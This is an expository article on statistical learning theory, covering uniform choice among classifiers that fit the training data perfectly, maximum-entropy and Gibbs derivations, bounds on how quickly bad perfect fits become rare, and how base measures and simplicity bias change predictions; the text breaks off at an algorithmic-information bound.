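# Uniform choice among classifiers with zero training error, and how regularisation changes which one is found

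## What does it mean to pick at random among classifiers that fit the training data perfectly?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. A learning algorithm uses n training examples, each an input paired with its label, to select one classifier from a large family. For a neural network, the family is the set of all functions the network can compute with different values of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it.

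The training error of a classifier h is the share of the n training examples that it mislabels. Its true error, E(h), is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. Only the training error is observable during learning, so the usual procedure, empirical risk minimisation, looks for a classifier that makes it as small as possible. A classifier with zero training error is a perfect fit, or interpolating classifier. All perfect fits are global minima of the training error, so the training error alone cannot be used to choose between them.

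An over-parameterised model, which usually means one with far more weights than training examples, can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. Martinetz and Martinetz (2022), in *Do highly over-parameterized neural networks generalize since bad solutions are rare?*, call a model over-parameterised if, for almost every training set of size n, the weight settings with zero training error fill a region of non-zero volume. These settings all classify the training inputs the same way but may classify other inputs differently.

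A counting argument from Denker and Wittner (1988), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, shows how much classifiers that fit the training data can disagree on unseen inputs. With three-bit inputs and a yes-or-no label, there are 8 possible inputs and 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Each new training example eliminates half of the remaining functions. After five examples, 8 functions remain, one for every way of labelling the three unseen inputs. One labels all three correctly, another gets all three wrong, and on average the 8 functions do no better than chance on these inputs. Denker and Wittner concluded that a network able to compute every function cannot generalise at all, since it needs every possible input as training data. If the architecture permits only 2^S₀ functions, about S₀ examples can be enough to identify one.

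Large neural networks can fit randomly labelled images, so they can also represent many functions that generalise badly. Martinetz and Martinetz observe that perfect fits with high true error always exist in over-parameterised models but seem to occur rarely in practice. Researchers can produce them deliberately by training on wrong labels, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that such minima occupy much smaller volumes of weight space. Explaining why they seem rare in practice requires an account of how an algorithm ends up at one perfect fit rather than another.

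The simplest account is the maximum-entropy assumption: without further knowledge, we expect the algorithm to choose each perfect fit with the same probability. *Rethinking Generalization of Classifiers in Separable Classes Scenarios and Over-Parameterized Regimes* (Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz, 2024) adopts this assumption. The probability that the chosen classifier's true error exceeds a threshold ε then equals the fraction of perfect fits whose true error exceeds ε. The paper shows that this fraction shrinks exponentially with the number of training examples n when the classes are separable.

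Their family of classifiers is finite, as it always is on a digital computer, so "the same probability" means one divided by the number of classifiers that fit the training data perfectly. For continuous weights, we must also choose a base measure Q, the distribution that defines what counts as equal probability. Q may be uniform over functions or over weights. The two choices can give very different predictions, but the derivation is the same for both.

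### Derivation from maximum entropy

The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes developed as a general tool of inference, recommends the most spread-out probability distribution that is compatible with the known facts. Relative entropy measures how far a distribution P over classifiers departs from the base measure Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(h) log[P(h)/Q(h)]

When Q is a probability distribution, D(P‖Q) is zero if P equals Q and positive otherwise, so maximising entropy relative to Q means minimising D(P‖Q).

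Suppose the only known fact is that training error is zero. Then P must place all its probability on perfect fits. Let V be the total base measure of the perfect fits, and let Q* be the base measure restricted to them: Q*(h) = Q(h)/V for a perfect fit and zero for anything else. Substituting Q = V·Q* on the perfect fits gives

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖Q*) + log(1/V)

The last term does not depend on P, and the term before it reaches its minimum, zero, only at P = Q*. Maximum entropy therefore gives Q*, the base measure restricted to perfect fits, and a "typical perfect fit" means a draw from Q*. If Q gives equal weight to every classifier in a finite set, Q* gives equal weight to those that fit perfectly.

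Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, in *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, identify the leftover term log(1/V) with the Shannon information that the training labels supply. In the three-bit example, V is 8/256 = 1/32, so five labels supply five bits. V also determines how many draws guess and check needs. This procedure draws from Q until a draw has zero training error. It samples Q* exactly and takes 1/V draws on average, which is 32 in the three-bit example and far too many to be practical for a realistic network and dataset.

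A weaker constraint produces a softer version of the same result. Suppose the known fact is only the average training error over many training runs. Write k(h) for the number of training examples that h mislabels, which is n times its training error. Minimising D(P‖Q) with this average fixed and total probability equal to one introduces two Lagrange multipliers, β and a, and setting the derivative with respect to P(h) to zero gives

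log[P(h)/Q(h)] + 1 + a + βk(h) = 0

P(h) = Q(h) exp(−βk(h)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a Gibbs distribution, the form that physicists use for a system at temperature 1/β, with training mistakes in the role of energy. Each mistake multiplies a classifier's weight by e^(−β). As β grows, imperfect classifiers lose their weight, perfect fits keep theirs, and the distribution approaches Q*. The probability left on imperfect classifiers is at most e^(−β)(1 − V)/V. With V = 1/32, β = 10 already pushes it below 0.2 per cent, but a smaller V calls for a larger β.

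Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, prove the limit for general loss functions and base measures. They minimise the average training loss plus λ times the relative entropy, which yields the Gibbs distribution with λ = 1/(βn), and then let λ go to zero. The limit is uniform over the minimisers relative to the base measure Q if the set of minimisers has positive measure under Q. If the set has measure zero, the limiting density is infinite on the minimisers and zero elsewhere, so it no longer defines a uniform choice. Regression with continuous weights has this problem, because fitting n target values exactly confines the weights to a surface with no volume. Classification mostly avoids it, because a small change in the weights usually leaves all n labels unchanged.

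### Origins in the statistical physics of learning

The idea goes back to a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. In *Large Automatic Learning, Rule Extraction, and Generalization*, Denker, Schwartz and colleagues noted that a network with more resources than a task requires has a vast number of solutions available, and does not settle on the symmetric, local ones that people prefer. Denker and Wittner then proposed the ensemble viewpoint, which considers a very large number of copies of one network, each with different weights that are never adjusted. Learning consists of discarding the copies that disagree with the training data.

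Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, did this numerically for a simple problem and networks with binary weights. The learning curve (accuracy as a function of the number of examples) depended only on how accuracy was distributed over the ensemble before learning. Martinetz and Martinetz later called this distribution the "density of classifiers", D(E), the amount of base measure at each true error E. It determines the learning curve because a classifier with true error E fits n independent examples perfectly with probability (1 − E)^n, regardless of its other properties.

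Tishby, Levin and Solla used statistical mechanics to develop a full probabilistic theory of the ensemble in 1989. Their restatement, *A Statistical Approach to Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), derives the Gibbs distribution by requiring that minimising error be equivalent to maximising likelihood. In *Maximum Entropy and Learning Theory* (1992), Bilbro and Van den Bout derived the same theory from the maximum-entropy principle alone, using the two-multiplier calculation shown earlier. Their derivation needs no statistical mechanics and applies to any model with adjustable parameters.

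Learning theorists studied the limit of large β using different terms. Haussler and colleagues call the set of perfect fits the "version space". The Gibbs algorithm, or Gibbs learner, draws one hypothesis at random from the prior restricted to that space. They describe it as the zero-temperature limit of the physicists' algorithm and contrast it with the Bayes algorithm, which takes a weighted vote of the whole version space on each new input. The vote makes the fewest mistakes when the prior correctly describes how targets arise, but the resulting rule may not belong to the family of classifiers.

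### Ignorance, model or benchmark

Authors rely on the assumption for three different purposes, and evidence against one of them need not touch the others.

Picking uniformly at random can express ignorance, meaning that we have no reason to favour one perfect fit over another. Martinetz, Linse and Martinetz introduce it in this sense, and Bilbro and Van den Bout likewise stress that a maximum-entropy estimate adds no assumptions about the training procedure. No experiment can refute a statement of ignorance, but the uniform choice still isn't neutral. Giving equal weight to all 256 Boolean functions of three bits implies that the training data carry no information about unseen inputs. Any more optimistic prediction comes from the choice of function family and base measure.

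Using the assumption as a model of training means claiming, empirically, that real algorithms end up at perfect fits roughly in proportion to their base measure. Bilbro and Van den Bout suggested that the outcome of training might depend more on the form of the model, the amount and noise of the data and the final training error than on the details of the procedure. They tested the Gibbs version on a small network whose 20 units spread along a line to match the density of the data. Over 5,000 training runs on random sets of 40 samples, the predicted errors were qualitatively right. Skewing the base measure away from the true density hardly changed the shape of the predicted learning curves once there were more than 20 samples. These results are encouraging but modest, since the task was not classification and they had no experience with models of more than about 50 parameters.

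This use also depends on a theoretical condition. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, a physics analysis from the same period, restricts its results to stochastic algorithms that lead to a Gibbs distribution over the weights. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the training loss, is not guaranteed to produce that distribution. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model of a neural network, gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation when the network is wide relative to its depth, so a uniform draw is a poor model of training in that case.

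The case just described is a counterexample to the volume hypothesis, which says that classifiers accurate on new data fill most of the weight space occupied by perfect fits. The claim that training samples uniformly from that space is a separate one. Accurate fits could fill most of the space while gradient descent is biased towards particular fits for other reasons. A random draw would then do well, but it would not describe how training works.

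The accuracy of a typical perfect fit is a benchmark for what the architecture and the data achieve before the training algorithm favours some perfect fits over others. It is more informative here than a worst-case guarantee. Classical theory uses VC dimension, a measure of how many labellings a family can produce, to bound the error of the worst perfect fit, which is always bad in an over-parameterised model. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares gradient-trained networks with random perfect fits on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. The advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the data grow.

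Uniform choice among perfect fits is a useful benchmark even for algorithms whose results it doesn't predict. *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks* (2021) compares four algorithms against it. Simulated annealing, a random search that gradually lowers the temperature, matched the true error of typical perfect fits. The other three, which do not sample the Gibbs distribution, had much lower true error.

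### Regularisation as reweighting

Departures from the uniform choice come from two places. Explicit regularisation is a penalty or constraint that the designer adds to the training objective, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. Implicit bias is a preference among perfect fits that arises from the training algorithm itself, with no stated penalty. Both leave the set of perfect fits as it was and change the probabilities within it:

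P(h) = r(h) Q*(h) / ⟨r⟩

Here r(h) is the preference for h, and ⟨r⟩ is its average over typical perfect fits. The uniform choice has r(h) = 1 for every h. Fixing the average of some penalty R(h) in the entropy calculation gives r(h) = exp(−λR(h)), where λ is the penalty's strength. The margin is the smallest score by which a unit-norm classifier gets a training example right. Requiring a margin of at least κ sets r to 1 for the fits that qualify and 0 for the rest. For implicit bias, researchers don't specify r in advance and have to infer it from theorems or repeated training runs.

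Martinetz and colleagues remark that margin-based or norm-based regularisation further reduces the probability of a bad outcome if it makes good perfect fits more likely. The mean true error under P equals the mean under Q* plus Cov(r, E)/⟨r⟩, where the covariance is taken over typical perfect fits. A preference r therefore lowers the mean true error exactly when this covariance is negative, which means the preference is stronger, on the whole, for the more accurate fits.

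An example in the plane shows how the choice among perfect fits affects true error. Suppose a classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre of a circle, so that a single angle describes it, and inputs are spread evenly around the circumference. The perfect fits then form an arc of angles, and each one's true error is its distance from the correct angle divided by 180°. If the arc is 36° wide and the correct angle is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, a uniform draw misses by a third of the width on average, or 12°, for a mean true error of 6.7 per cent. The max-margin classifier sits at the midpoint and misses by a quarter of the width on average, or 9°, for a mean true error of 5 per cent. A designer can reach the midpoint by raising the required margin κ until only one classifier qualifies. Gradient descent can approach it without a penalty, because it converges to the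 max-margin solution on linearly separable data, as Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018.

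## How fast do bad perfect fits become rare as training data are added?

With the line through a circle, each new training example can cut off part of the arc of perfect fits, and the lines farthest from the correct angle are the most likely to be removed. Something similar happens in any family of classifiers. Call a classifier bad if its true error is at least some threshold ε, such as 0.1. Martinetz and colleagues proved that the share of perfect fits that are bad declines exponentially as training examples are added. This follows from a short counting argument, provided that the family also contains classifiers with no true error.

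### The exponential bound

Let |H| be the number of classifiers in the family and |H₀| the number whose true error is zero. With continuous weights, volumes replace these counts.

For a bad classifier, the probability (1 − E)^n of surviving all n training examples is at most (1 − ε)^n, or about 0.5 per cent when ε = 0.1 and n = 50. There are at most |H| − |H₀| bad classifiers, so on average no more than (|H| − |H₀|)(1 − ε)^n of them fit the training data perfectly. The error-free classifiers fit every training set, so there are always at least |H₀| perfect fits. Dividing the first number by the second gives

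mean share of bad perfect fits ≤ R(1 − ε)^n ≤ R e^(−εn), with R = (|H| − |H₀|)/|H₀|

To bring this share down to δ, a learner needs at most ln(R/δ)/ε examples. This bound grows with the logarithm of R, so doubling R adds only about seven examples at ε = 0.1. An algorithm that does not choose uniformly could still favour bad fits, but Martinetz and Martinetz point out that this bias would have to be exponentially strong to cancel the decline in their share.

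Classical bounds require far more data because they rule out every bad fit. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, starts from the same sum of survival probabilities. The average number of surviving bad classifiers is an upper limit on the probability that at least one survives. So with probability at least 1 − δ, none survives once |H|(1 − ε)^n falls to δ, which takes ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples. A network with 11.2 million weights of 32 bits each has about 2^358,000,000 weight settings, and for ε = 0.1 this formula gives about 2.5 billion examples. R does not have to grow with the network as |H| does, because it stays the same if extra weights multiply the numbers of bad and error-free classifiers by the same factor.

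VC theory extends the worst-case guarantee to infinite families. For a family with VC dimension v, the probability that any bad perfect fit exists is at most

2(2en/v)^v e^(−εn/2)

This bound exceeds one, and so guarantees nothing, until n is many times larger than v. In an over-parameterised network, v is usually much larger than n.

### Two toy problems

Martinetz and colleagues compared their bound with the VC bound on points spread evenly over a disc, with two empty wedges of 3.6° each separating the two classes. The classifier is a straight line through the centre, so v = 2. They asked how many training examples are needed to reduce the chance that the true error exceeds 0.1 to 25 per cent. They report 363 examples from the VC bound and 60 from their own, while about 8 were enough in the experiment.

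Two inputs to this comparison need correcting, though neither changes the conclusion. The VC formula already reaches 25 per cent at 312 examples, and at 363 it gives about 2.6 per cent. The exponential bound uses R = 98, but the angles given for it, 360° for all directions and 7.2° for the error-free ones, yield R = 49 and 53 examples. The 7.2° figure counts the same range twice, because a separating line passes through both wedges at once. Its direction can vary by only 3.6°, which gives R = 99 and brings the requirement back to 60.

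This experiment used the perceptron algorithm, which does not sample uniformly. It starts from a random weight vector of unit length, goes through the training data, and adds yx to the weights whenever it misclassifies a point x with label y = ±1. It stops when no mistakes remain. Martinetz and colleagues ran it 10,000 times for each n and tested each resulting classifier on 100,000 new points.

We can calculate how uniform choice would have done for a line through the centre. Let L be the width of the arc of perfect fits as a fraction of 180°, and ignore the narrow wedges. The correct direction is equally likely to be anywhere in the arc, so a uniform draw has a true error above ε with probability (1 − ε/L)² if L is larger than ε, and 0 otherwise. With n examples, L has density n(n − 1)L(1 − L)^(n−2). Averaged over L, the probability is 26 per cent for n = 8 and 23 per cent for n = 9, so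 a uniform sampler would also need 8 or 9 examples. The perceptron algorithm did about as well as uniform choice here, and the gap between 60 and 8 comes from the bound.

Part of that gap arises because the bound treats every bad classifier as if its true error were exactly ε. In this problem true errors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so most bad lines have errors well above 0.1. Using each line's actual error reduces the number of examples required from 60 to 25. Most of the remaining gap comes from dividing by |H₀|, which is only 1 per cent of directions, although the whole arc of perfect fits is much wider at small n.

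Martinetz and colleagues then replaced the two coordinates with all 65 of their products up to degree 10. The classifier now has 65 weights and at most 50 training examples, so it is over-parameterised. The VC bound is 8,592 examples, but the perceptron algorithm needed about 16. Multiplying the number of weights by more than 30 therefore only doubled the number of examples needed, which fits their remark that a higher-dimensional weight space need not have a much larger R.

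However, they chose R for the polynomial to make the bound match the results, rather than calculating it. A value found this way is not a count of classifiers. For the straight line, for example, the curve R(0.9)^n passes through 25 per cent at n = 8 only if R is about 0.6, but the true value is 99. The experiments do support the exponential rate. On a logarithmic scale, the shares of runs with errors above 0.05 and 0.1 fell roughly along straight lines with slopes of 0.05 and 0.1.

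### The density of classifiers and the learning curve

On most real problems no classifier is error-free. Then |H₀| = 0, R is infinite and the bound is useless. A more general calculation multiplies the density of classifiers, D(E), by the survival probability (1 − E)^n. After normalisation, the surviving classifiers have the density

p_n(E) = (1 − E)^n D(E) / ∫(1 − E′)^n D(E′) dE′

and the mean true error of a typical perfect fit is

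E_n = ∫ E p_n(E) dE

Multiplying D(E) by a constant changes neither formula, so a larger network learns from data just as fast as a smaller one if its D(E) has the same shape, however many more classifiers it contains. The formula for E_n also applies to networks that memorise random labels. With ten equally likely classes, every classifier has a true error of 0.9, so D(E) is a single spike and E_n stays at 0.9 for every n.

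Bad fits still become exponentially rare when the smallest true error in the family, E_min, is above zero. Call a classifier bad if its true error is at least E_min + ε, and let g be the share of the base measure with a true error below E_min + ε/2. A bad classifier fits all n training examples with probability at most (1 − E_min − ε)^n, while a classifier counted in g fits them with probability at least (1 − E_min − ε/2)^n. Martinetz and Martinetz divide the first bound by the second and find that the average volume of bad perfect fits, relative to the average volume of all perfect fits, is at most e^(−εn/2)/g. The factor 1/g is large if good classifiers are rare before training, but it does not depend directly on the number of weights.

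How the error falls with n depends on the shape of D(E). Haussler and colleagues had already sorted finite families into "error shells", groups of functions with the same true error. In one of their examples, a linear classifier has d weights that can only be +1 or −1. If j of its weights differ from the correct ones, its true error is arccos(1 − 2j/d)/π, and the number of such classifiers is the binomial coefficient "d choose j". For large d, their bound on the error of every perfect fit falls slowly at first and then drops to zero at α = n/d = 1.448. A non-rigorous calculation from physics puts the drop for a random perfect fit at 1.245. Bounds based only on |H| or the VC dimension would require about d^(3/2) examples. D(E) depends on the task as well as the family, as another of their examples shows. The learner must find which of d yes-or-no inputs have to be "yes" for the answer to be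 "yes". If the correct answer is always "yes", about log₂ d examples suffice, but if it is always "no", the error falls only gradually.

For neural networks, Martinetz and colleagues did not measure D(E) but assumed a form for it:

D(E) = (E − E_min)^(a−1) (1 − E)^(b−1)

between E_min and 1, where a controls how fast the density rises from E_min and b how fast it falls towards 1. Multiplying by (1 − E)^n simply replaces b with b + n. The result is a beta distribution stretched over the interval from E_min to 1, and its mean is

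E_n = E_min + (1 − E_min) a/(a + b + n)

Let η = a + b, and let E_0 be the mean true error at n = 0, which is usually the error of random guessing. The learning curve becomes

E_n = E_min + (E_0 − E_min)/(1 + n/η)

The excess over E_min has halved when n = η, and for large n it falls as 1/n. The line through the circle is the special case E_min = 0 and a = b = 1, which gives E_n = 1/(n + 2).

### Fits to trained networks

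Martinetz and colleagues fitted this curve to networks trained on MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. They used ResNets, which are convolutional image networks with shortcuts between layers, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. For each n they trained 50 networks to zero training error, each with new training images and new initial weights. They used no weight decay or data augmentation. E_0 was 0.9 throughout, which is the error of guessing among ten classes. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted values.

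| Data | Network | Weights (millions) | E_min | η | E_n at n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ResNet18 | 11.2 | 0.0035 | 65 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | ResNet101 | 42.5 | 0.003 | 60 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP, 3 layers | 12.8 | 0.363 | 4,700 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLP, 8 layers | 40.5 | 0.360 | 6,000 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 11.2 | 0.095 | 4,000 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 42.5 | 0.067 | 3,700 | 0.12 |

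For ResNet101 on CIFAR-10, for example, 1 + 50,000/3,700 is 14.5. Dividing the initial excess of 0.833 by 14.5 gives 0.057, and adding E_min gives a predicted error of 0.124. The larger ResNet has a lower E_min and a smaller η than the smaller one on both datasets, so it learns faster despite having almost four times as many weights. The larger MLP has a slightly lower E_min than the smaller one but a larger η, and its predicted error is still higher at 50,000 images.

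The curve fits well overall but poorly for small n on CIFAR-10, where the trained networks made fewer errors than it predicts. The mismatch is also larger for the MLPs. Martinetz and colleagues suggest that a and b may vary with E, that the true upper limit of D(E) may be below 1, and that an approximation in the formula for E_n may be less accurate when n is small. A training algorithm that prefers accurate fits would also lead to fewer errors than the curve predicts.

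These fits support the shape of the curve but provide little evidence about whether training chooses uniformly. E_min and η were free parameters, fitted to the test errors of the trained networks. If training reached every level of error with half as many examples as uniform choice, its results would lie on the same kind of curve with η halved, and the fit would be just as good. The 1/n decline is not specific to uniform choice either, since the VC bound has the same form, up to logarithmic factors, for any algorithm that finds a perfect fit when an error-free classifier exists.

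A real test would measure D(E) from random weights, use it to predict the learning curve with no free parameters, and compare the prediction with trained networks. But random draws cannot measure the low-error part of D(E) that matters for networks of this size. The MNIST fit for ResNet18 corresponds to a = 58.5 and b = 6.5. If that density were correct, a random weight setting would have a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹ of fitting 1,000 training images.

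### The average of a ratio

The formula for E_n also relies on a step that can fail even if the choice is exactly uniform. Let V be the volume of perfect fits for a given training set and f the share of them that are bad. Under uniform choice, the probability of a bad outcome is the average of f over training sets, written ⟨f⟩. The formula with D(E) instead divides the average volume of bad perfect fits, ⟨fV⟩, by the average volume of all perfect fits, ⟨V⟩. The two are related by

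⟨fV⟩/⟨V⟩ = ⟨f⟩ + Cov(f, V)/⟨V⟩

The ratio of averages gives extra weight to training sets that leave many perfect fits. It is an upper bound on ⟨f⟩ only if the covariance is zero or positive, meaning that the share of bad fits does not tend to fall as the set of perfect fits grows. The bound with R avoids this problem because |H₀| is the same for every training set.

The condition holds for the line through the circle. A wider arc contains a larger share of bad lines, since (1 − ε/L)² increases with L. For ε = 0.1, the ratio of averages is (0.9)^(n+1), which falls below 25 per cent at 13 examples. A real uniform draw falls below that level at 8 or 9. The formula also gives a mean true error of 1/(n + 2), but the correct value is 2/(3(n + 1)), a third of the average arc width. For large n the formula overstates the error by half, although it correctly declines as 1/n.

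Martinetz and Martinetz argue that a zero or positive covariance is more plausible than a negative one. When V equals the volume of the whole family, f is the share of bad classifiers before any training, which is usually high. They show that the condition holds if the average volume of bad fits is a convex function of V, and that only a more complicated relationship could violate it. They do not establish which classifiers and tasks satisfy the condition.

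Physicists call the ratio of averages the annealed approximation and the correct average over training sets the quenched average. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby compared the two for several single-layer networks in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). The annealed curve was a very good approximation when the network could represent the correct rule exactly, but it generally had the wrong shape when the network could not. *SETOL* (2025), a theory of deep learning based on statistical physics, repeats this warning.

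For deep networks the evidence is less direct. *Exploring the Function Space of Deep-Learning Machines* (2017) uses the same factor (1 − E)^n, with the caveat that the results should be only qualitatively correct. *Generalisation and the Risk--Entropy Curve* (2022) reports that the annealed prediction for deep models gives a considerably higher error than is observed in practice. It attributes the gap to differences between training sets, which eliminate more of the high-error weights than the average volumes suggest. A positive covariance would produce a gap in this direction, but where the observed error comes from trained networks, a bias towards accurate fits could also contribute.

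### Checks by random sampling

Guess and check can test the formula directly on small problems. Martinetz and Martinetz did this with networks of leaky ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by 0.1. The networks had no bias terms, so rescaling all the weights left every label unchanged. Drawing weights uniformly from the unit sphere therefore covered all the functions the network could compute.

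Their synthetic data came from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 10 dimensions, centred at +1 and −1 on one axis. The best possible classifier has a true error of 2.28 per cent. They measured D(E) from one million random weight vectors, testing each on 10,000 points. Then, for each n, they drew 1,000 training sets and sampled weights for each set until they found a perfect fit. Each training set counts once, whatever its V, so this procedure measures the quenched average.

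Two networks, one with 10 hidden units and 120 weights and the other with 100 hidden units and 1,200 weights, had almost the same D(E), and their perfect fits had almost the same errors. At n = 30, about three quarters of the fits from either network had a true error below 0.2. Of 1,000 fits, one from the smaller network and none from the larger had an error above 0.4. For both networks, the measured mean errors agreed closely with the formula.

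A network with ten hidden layers of ten units (1,020 weights) learned more slowly. Many of its random weight settings assign the same class to every input, which puts a large peak in D(E) at 0.5. These settings can fit the training set perfectly only if all its examples belong to one class, which happens half the time when n = 2. Such training sets have many perfect fits, and a large share of them are bad, so the covariance is positive. The formula was therefore too high for some values of n and never too low.

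The results were similar for MNIST images of the digits 1 and 2. Networks with 1,568 and 7,860 weights matched the formula, and at n = 24 about three quarters of their perfect fits had a true error below 0.2. Martinetz and Martinetz also sampled the much larger networks VGG19 and ResNet18, with at most ten training images per class.

These experiments test the formula under uniform choice, with D(E) measured independently and no parameters fitted. They involve no training algorithm, so they cannot show that training chooses uniformly. They also cover only small n, because the search for a perfect fit quickly becomes too slow as n grows. The experiment with the deep network on Gaussian data had to stop at n = 22.

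### Label noise

Noisy labels can make the covariance negative. Suppose each label is wrong with probability ρ, independently of the input, and let the teacher be the rule that produced the correct labels. True error is measured against the noisy labels, so the teacher has a true error of ρ. It fits the training data perfectly only if none of the n labels is wrong, which has probability (1 − ρ)^n.

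An invented example shows how badly the ratio of averages can then fail. Suppose the teacher has 0.1 per cent of the base measure, and the rest is spread over a vast collection of arbitrary functions that are right half the time. Let ρ = 0.1 and n = 100. About one training set in 38,000 has no wrong labels. In that case the teacher fits perfectly, V is about 0.001 and nearly every draw is the teacher. For all other training sets, the teacher does not fit perfectly, V is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and every perfect fit has a true error of 0.5.

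The average of V comes almost entirely from the rare clean training sets, so the ratio of averages puts the share of bad fits at about 3 × 10⁻²³ and the mean error at 0.1. But for more than 99.99 per cent of training sets, the only perfect fits have an error of 0.5. The share of bad fits is low exactly when V is large, and this negative covariance makes the bound fail. Each classifier still survives with probability (1 − E)^n, and D(E) is correct, but the ratio of averages is the wrong way to calculate the average share.

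Real networks are less extreme, because they can follow the teacher on most inputs and make exceptions for the wrong labels. The learning curve is still wrong for them. It predicts that, with enough data, the error of a typical perfect fit approaches E_min, which is ρ if nothing in the family beats the teacher. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove that for deep networks with binary weights the error approaches 2ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.18 instead of 0.10 when ρ = 0.1.

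The sampling experiments hardly tested this situation. The Gaussian clouds overlap, but at n = 30 about half of the training sets contain no point on the wrong side of the best boundary. Points on the wrong side also tend to lie close to that boundary, so shifting it slightly is often enough to fit them. By contrast, wrong labels that are independent of the input can occur anywhere, including deep inside a class.

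A family too small to fit the noisy labels may contain no perfect fits, in which case the learner chooses a classifier with the lowest training error. Survival then means making no more training mistakes than any other classifier, and (1 − E)^n no longer gives its probability. Haussler and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, [1 − (√E − √E_min)²]^n, which can fall much more slowly. For E_min = 0.1 and E = 0.2, the bound shrinks by about 1.7 per cent per example. In a family with an error-free member, a classifier with a true error of 0.1 is just as far from the best classifier, but its survival probability falls by 10 per cent with each example.

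For perfect fits to noisy data, it is sounder to calculate the logarithm of V for a typical training set, because a few unusually clean training sets cannot dominate the result. Chen and El Alaoui (2026) do this for linear classifiers when α is small, in *How abundant are good interpolators?*. They prove that all but an exponentially small fraction of perfect fits have nearly the same true error. In their simulations, trained classifiers had lower true error than this.

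## Is the choice uniform over functions or over weights?

Changing the base measure changes D(E), and therefore every prediction about typical perfect fits. In the three-bit example, a uniform choice over all 256 functions does no better than chance on unseen inputs, because the 8 functions that fit any five labelled inputs split evenly on each of the other three. If all eight inputs are equally likely, the average true error falls from 50 per cent with no examples to 18.75 per cent with five, but only because the learner has memorised five of the eight answers.

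A training algorithm adjusts weights, and each weight setting determines a function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) calls this correspondence the parameter-function map. Many weight settings give the same function, and some functions are produced by far more settings than others. Under a uniform choice over weights, the probability P(f) of a function f is the share of weight space that produces it.

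### One family, four base measures

A single unit with three weights is small enough for an exact calculation. Each input bit is coded as +1 or −1, and the unit outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. It can compute only 14 of the 256 functions of three bits. If one weight is larger in size than the other two combined, the output copies or inverts the corresponding input, which gives 6 functions. Otherwise the output is a majority vote of the three inputs, some of them possibly inverted, which gives the other 8.

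Suppose the correct rule is to copy x₁, and the training inputs are (+1, +1, +1), (+1, +1, −1) and (+1, −1, +1), all labelled +1. Of the 14 functions, only copying x₁ and a plain majority vote fit these examples. They disagree about (+1, −1, −1). The last column of the table gives the probability that a random perfect fit is the correct function.

| Base measure | Probability of each copying or inverting function | Probability of each majority vote | Probability of the correct function after three examples |
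|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the 14 functions | 7.1% | 7.1% | 50% |
| Weights uniform in a cube | 8.3% | 6.3% | 57% |
| Weights uniform on a sphere | 10.8% | 4.4% | 71% |
| Each weight equal to v³, with the v's uniform in a cube | 14.7% | 1.5% | 91% |

The family of functions and the training data are the same in every row. In the last row, the unit stores each weight as the cube of an adjustable number v, which makes very unequal weights more common. If the correct rule were the majority vote, the order would reverse, and the last row would give the correct function only 9 per cent of the time.

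*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), an online post, illustrates the same ambiguity with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random in the disc.

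The base measure also determines what counts as regularisation. A uniform choice over weights is unregularised if the base measure is itself uniform over weights, because r(f) is then 1 for every f. If the base measure is uniform over functions, the same choice reweights the functions, with r(f) proportional to P(f).

### Simplicity bias in random networks

The claim that simple functions take up most of the weight space goes back to Valle Pérez and colleagues. They drew random weights for a network with seven Boolean inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units (which pass positive inputs and output zero for negative ones) and one Boolean output. Seven Boolean inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can represent almost all of them. If the functions were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all give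 different functions.

In the experiment, some functions appeared many times. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), a form of Zipf's law, so the most common had a probability of about 1.1 per cent. If this curve is extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. That figure is an extrapolation, because ten billion draws cannot measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰.

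All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. It measures the size of the dictionary that a standard compression algorithm builds for a function's 128 outputs, listed in a fixed order. A list with repeating patterns needs only a small dictionary. Lempel-Ziv complexity stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the list, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

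Valle Pérez and colleagues explain the pattern with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

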